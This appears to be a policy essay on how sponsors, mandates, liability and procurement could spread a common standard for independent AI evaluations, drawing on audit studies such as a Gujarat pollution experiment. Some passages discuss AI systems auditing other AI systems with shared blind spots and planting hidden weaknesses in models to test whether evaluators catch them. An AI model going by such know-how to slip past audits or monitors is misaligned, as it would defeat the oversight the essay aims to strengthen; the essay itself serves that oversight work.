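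Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) give reasons to expect that only a small share of evaluation work will be common to different uses of a model. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, they argue that a finding from one setting should not automatically be applied to a different workplace, group of users or purpose. The same model may draft emails and screen job applicants, and perhaps only the screening needs an independent evaluation. Their argument seems weaker for dangerous capabilities, because a model that can help someone make a weapon can probably do so whichever company hosts it.

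Evaluators could also share tools and staff. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI. With common methods, these employees could move between organisations without retraining and check each other's work more easily. Eight organisations, including METR and the research institute RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to coordinate on shared standards, so at least some evaluators see a benefit in them.

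However, much of the value of testing goes to people who don't adopt the standard. If a test prevents a cyberattack on a power grid, most of the people it protects will never have dealt with the developer or the evaluator. Test results also go out of date sooner than report formats and trained staff do. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so if an evaluation starts at release and takes a month, its results describe the developer's newest model for only about a month.

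A developer may also lose by taking part. Suppose a good result brings it $10 million in extra sales and a bad one costs it $40 million. A developer with a 90 percent chance of a good result expects to gain $5 million, while one with a 70 percent chance expects to lose $5 million. So the developers that volunteer will tend to be those that least need testing. Once most developers publish results, though, buyers who notice that a report is missing may assume the developer has something to hide, which gives developers with mediocre results a reason to publish too.

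Wide adoption could even make testing worse if everyone adopts the same blind spot. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) raises this problem for AI systems that audit other AI systems, since two systems built on the same model are likely to miss the same faults. If a system and its auditor each miss a fraction $p$ of faults, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the fraction that both miss is

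$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two evaluators each miss a share $p$ of 10 percent of faults, 1 percent of faults get past both when their misses are unrelated, and 5.5 percent when the correlation is 0.5. A standard that made every evaluator use the same AI grader would raise the correlation. It would be safer to standardise the report and a core set of tests, and let evaluators add tests of their own.

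An evaluation standard therefore probably has network effects, but weaker ones than a disc format has. They should be strongest for a common report format and for tests of dangerous capabilities, and weakest for judgements about a particular use.

### What each group would gain

Evaluators would probably have to change the most. They would need to rebuild tests and retrain staff, and they might lose some of what sets them apart. Apollo Research, for example, is known for tests of deception, and SecureBio for tests for biological risks. In return, hosts could give evaluators a place to run tests, and deployers could read their results.

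Money for new software and training would help small evaluators, but access to models may matter more to them. Researchers who probe a model risk losing access to it or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). A developer could offer deeper access to any qualified evaluator that follows the standard, which no foundation can do by itself.

Foundations are also unlikely to outspend developers. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on embedded evaluation, in which outside staff work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, while the UK AI Security Institute reports annual funding of £66 million. But the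 announcement also says no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it. A fairly small grant to write those standards could influence how evaluators use much larger sums.

A cloud host would need staff, computing power and secure places to run tests, and it might annoy developers whose models it sells. Its main gain would come from customers who prefer a host that shows the results. Small cash payments are unlikely to interest the largest hosts, just as a few cents per domain name did not interest Dutch internet providers. Ready-to-run test software, or a large customer that insists on results, seems more promising. A host could also act as a sponsor by giving evaluators free computing time, which costs the host less than the list price. It should offer this to all qualified evaluators on the same terms, because otherwise it could reward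 the ones that rate its models highly.

Deployers would have to learn to read the reports, require them in contracts and sometimes turn down a cheaper model. There are too many deployers to pay individually. In a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 91 percent of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one part of the business. Free contract wording or lower insurance premiums could reach more deployers.

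A legal benefit could also serve as an inducement. In May 2026 Connecticut passed a law creating a pilot scheme in which up to five approved evaluators assess AI systems, and verified companies can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This costs the state little at first, but if an evaluation was lax, an injured person's case could become harder to win.

### An invented example with three adopters

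In the following example, one evaluator, one host and one deployer are deciding whether to adopt a standard. All the figures are invented.

| | Cost of adopting | Gain if the evaluator adopts | Gain if the host adopts | Gain if the deployer adopts | Result if all adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 8 | – | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Host | 6 | 2 | – | 6 | 2 |
| Deployer | 4 | 3 | 3 | – | 2 |

All three would be better off if they all adopted, but none would adopt alone. A sponsor that uses divide and conquer can get all three to adopt by paying only the deployer, which needs 4. The deployer's adoption is then worth 6 to the host, which covers the host's cost. Once both have adopted, the evaluator gains 10 from adopting, more than its cost of 8.

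If the sponsor starts with the evaluator, it has to pay 8. The host gains only 2 from the evaluator, so the sponsor must pay the host another 4. The deployer then joins without payment, for a total of 12. The other four orders cost between 7 and 9. Bernstein and Winter's rule also puts the deployer first, because the evaluator and the host each gain more from the deployer than the deployer gains from them.

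A guarantee against loss would cost the sponsor nothing if all three trusted it and joined. The largest possible claim is 8, from an evaluator that was the only one to join.

The low cost of starting with the deployer depends heavily on how much the host values the deployer's adoption. If the host gained 2 from it instead of 6, the same order would cost 8, while starting with the host would cost 7. Even after everyone had joined, the host would be 2 short of breaking even, before counting any payment.

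The assumption of a single deployer matters even more. Suppose there are ten small ones instead. Each still has a cost of 4 and gains 3 from the host and 3 from the evaluator, but brings the host and the evaluator only a tenth as much as the large deployer did. Paying all ten first would cost 40. The cheapest plan is now to pay the host 6 and the evaluator 3, after which the deployers join without payment. A sponsor should therefore start with deployers only if it can find one big enough to matter to the others, such as a national government or a very large hospital group.

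The example also assumes that the adopters receive enough of the benefit. If half of each gain went to the public instead, the evaluator would lose 3, the host 2 and the deployer 1, even if all three adopted. Starting with the deployer would then cost the sponsor 10. Even a sponsor that everyone trusted would have to pay at least 6 to cover these losses, because assuring adopters that the others will join would not remove them. If adopting costs the same again with each new generation of models, the sponsor would have to keep paying.

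Finally, the example leaves out the developer. If the developer refuses access, the evaluator has nothing to report and the sponsor has wasted the 4 it spent. The sponsor should secure access before paying anyone to rely on the results.

### Who should pay the evaluators

An evaluator that depends on the companies it tests may be too lenient with them. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

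*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides some of the best evidence on how to fix this. It reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own auditors and often paid them less than the required readings cost to take. Auditors could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for inaccurate reporting. Even so, 29 percent of audits under these rules falsely reported a reading within the legal limit.

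The experiment covered 473 plants and put a random half under new rules. Each of these plants had to use a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat fee from a central pool. An independent agency repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. Auditors became 80 percent less likely to report a false pass, and the plants reduced their pollution. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement probably did not come from using more honest auditors.

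Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed, though they have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits* reports an experiment that separated choosing an auditor from paying one. Auditors were more lenient when the supplier they were checking had both chosen and paid them, but not when it had only paid them. They did not think more highly of a supplier that had chosen them, so they seem to have been returning a favour.

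Vannutelli finds that municipal finances improved after a reform replaced politicians' choice of auditor with random assignment. *Audit Centralization and Audit Quality*, a study of Chinese cities, finds that provincial control of audit budgets and staffing increased detection of suspicious spending by more than 50 percent. Detection also improved under auditors who were already in place, which suggests that resources and incentives mattered more than who was chosen.

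| Way of paying or choosing | Main advantage | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | The company does not control the evaluator's fee | The company still controls access |
| Random assignment | The company cannot shop for a lenient evaluator | Few evaluators are qualified in each field |
| Payment for detected faults | Leniency no longer pays | Exaggeration pays, and good conduct by developers ends the income |
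| Payment for accuracy | Neither leniency nor exaggeration pays | Someone has to repeat the tests |

Kalkar and colleagues favour a compulsory pool. Companies would pay fees into it, and an independent administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Drug companies have similarly paid fees for US government reviews of their products since 1992. If AI developers had combined annual revenue of $100 billion, a 0.1 percent levy would raise $100 million a year. A voluntary pool would be weaker. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on its platforms, but the board still relies on Meta for further money.

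Random assignment would be hard to copy directly, because if only two organisations can test a model for biological weapons risks, a developer can get to know both. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the administrator first screen evaluators for competence, then choose among the qualified ones by rotation or competitive selection. A company could object to an evaluator over a conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not pick the replacement.

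Repeating a test is also harder for an AI model than for a chimney. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a repeat takes substantial time and computing power, may need a nearly identical version of the model, and can give different results because models do not always answer the same way. If tests were repeated less often, penalties for false reports would have to be larger to deter them. For example, if the chance of a check fell from one in five, as in Gujarat, to one in twenty, the smallest penalty that works would be four times as large.

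Evaluators paid for each fault they detect have nothing to find when developers behave well, a problem Bova and colleagues identified. A sponsor could get around this by planting faults. It could give an openly available model a hidden weakness and send it to evaluators among their ordinary work. Suppose a careful evaluator finds 80 percent of planted faults and a careless one finds 10 percent. If evaluators must find at least two out of three to be paid, about 90 percent of careful evaluators would pass and only 3 percent of careless ones. Forensic laboratories already use proficiency tests, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding such tests in evaluators' routine work where possible. It would be hard, though, to plant faults that resemble dangers nobody has thought of.

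Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The newspaper also describes a letter in which more than 100 AI researchers said that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier developers and that their pay should not depend on their findings. Read strictly, the letter might rule out even accuracy pay, although accuracy pay rewards evaluators for agreeing with a second test, whatever the result.

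Money from a standard's backer creates a different conflict of interest. Even an evaluator that is strict with developers has a reason to overlook the standard's flaws if its grant depends on the standard's success. A backer that wants to show that AI is dangerous could also favour evaluators who share that view. The backer could reduce these risks by paying for completed work, letting a separate body choose the evaluators, and funding someone else to look for weaknesses in the tests.

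Brundage and colleagues consider insurers, levies, pools and business customers as alternative sources of money, but do not yet recommend any of them because there is little evidence on which works best.

### Objections to paying for adoption

Adopters may take the money and change very little. Hospitals bought record systems that did not share records, and an evaluator could likewise fill in the standard's template with shallow tests. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a sponsor ask for a testing plan in advance and pay as the evaluator delivers the data, the supporting evidence and the report. They would also let an evaluator report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer cannot pass the evaluation by withholding information.

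It is harder to check whether deployers use the evaluation results. A bank can request a report, ignore it and buy the model it had already chosen. A sponsor could subsidize only contracts that set a maximum failure rate and let the bank cancel if the model exceeds it. Such a contract would be better evidence that the bank uses the results, though the bank could set the maximum so high that no model would exceed it.

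A richer sponsor might also spread a lenient standard. If leniency would save developers $200 million a year and a foundation has $20 million to promote a stricter one, the developers can outbid it. One defence is to standardise the measurement without fixing the pass mark. If every report gives the failure rate, a hospital can require a rate of at most 0.1 percent while a marketing firm accepts 1 percent. Publishing the rate does not help if the sponsor has made the questions too easy, so someone with no stake in the result also has to check what the tests measure.

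Even a well-meaning sponsor could spread a test before anyone knows whether it works, and wide use would then make a poor test look credible. Kalkar and colleagues argue that trust in a method should rest on evidence of what it can measure, not on its popularity, and that requirements should expand as methods improve. A sponsor could therefore pay for validation first and adoption later. The drawback of waiting is that each evaluator's own methods become more established in the meantime.

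Exclusive terms could create competition law problems. Authorities may object if a powerful company uses them to shut out a rival standard, or if several cloud hosts agree to reject every model without a certain certificate. The legal risk would depend on the country and the agreement's details. A sponsor can avoid much of this risk by leaving out exclusivity, and would lose little, since an evaluator can often report the same results in two formats. Anthropic's agreement with Accenture is non-exclusive on both sides, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

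### Requiring tests instead of paying for them

Paying developers to be tested voluntarily works worst for those that most need testing. In the earlier example of good and bad results, a developer with a 50 percent chance of a good result would expect to lose $15 million, so a sponsor would have to offer it at least that much. A voluntary scheme therefore has to pay the riskiest developers the most or leave them out. A mandate can cover all developers, whether or not each one expects the others to join.

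A mandate also makes sense when testing mostly benefits the public, because developers have to keep testing even when it isn't profitable. In a US poll that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 86 percent of people favoured compulsory independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would require very large frontier developers to undergo an independent assessment every six months.

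However, a mandate can lock a bad test into law, and a country may be unable to enforce the mandate on foreign developers. It could also create more work than competent evaluators can handle. Suppose ten developers each need two assessments a year, and each assessment occupies ten people for three months. That would take 50 person-years, which the few hundred existing specialists could supply. Assessing 10,000 separate uses of AI, with one person spending three months on each, would take 2,500 person-years. Brundage and colleagues warn that stronger demand can encourage auditors to produce a lot of poor work quickly, so a broad mandate introduced too early could lead to many worthless reports.

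Liability leaves a company free to decide how to prevent harm, and it costs the government little until someone sues. It does not by itself lead companies to a common standard, since each can choose the tests it thinks a court will respect. Liability is also weakest for catastrophes that would bankrupt the company.

Insurers have a more direct interest in good tests. An insurer that covers a $100 million loss expects to pay $2 million a year if the annual chance of that loss is 2 percent, and $1 million if it is 1 percent. If a test reliably identifies the safer customers, the insurer can charge them up to $1 million less. Brundage and colleagues think insurers are natural buyers of audits for this reason. But an insurer needs past claims to estimate the chance of a loss, and it will have few or none for the worst AI accidents.

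Procurement fits the three-adopter example best. A government that refuses to buy AI systems without a standard report takes the place of the large deployer. It bears the cost of 4 and gains 6 once the others adopt, so nobody needs a subsidy. This works only if the government buys enough to influence hosts and is willing to reject a system it wants. Otherwise, suppliers will treat the report as a formality.

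Payments would still have some use alongside these measures. In the version with ten small deployers, if a law required the host to display standard results, the host would bear its own cost of 6, and a sponsor would need to pay only the evaluator's 3 to bring in everyone else. Payments could also fund training for evaluators before a mandate begins and help small evaluators meet its requirements.

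If a sponsor pays evaluators to adopt a standard six months before the law requires it, the sponsor gains at most six months of earlier adoption. If it spends the same money on training people and finding out whether the tests work, the benefits can continue after the law takes effect.
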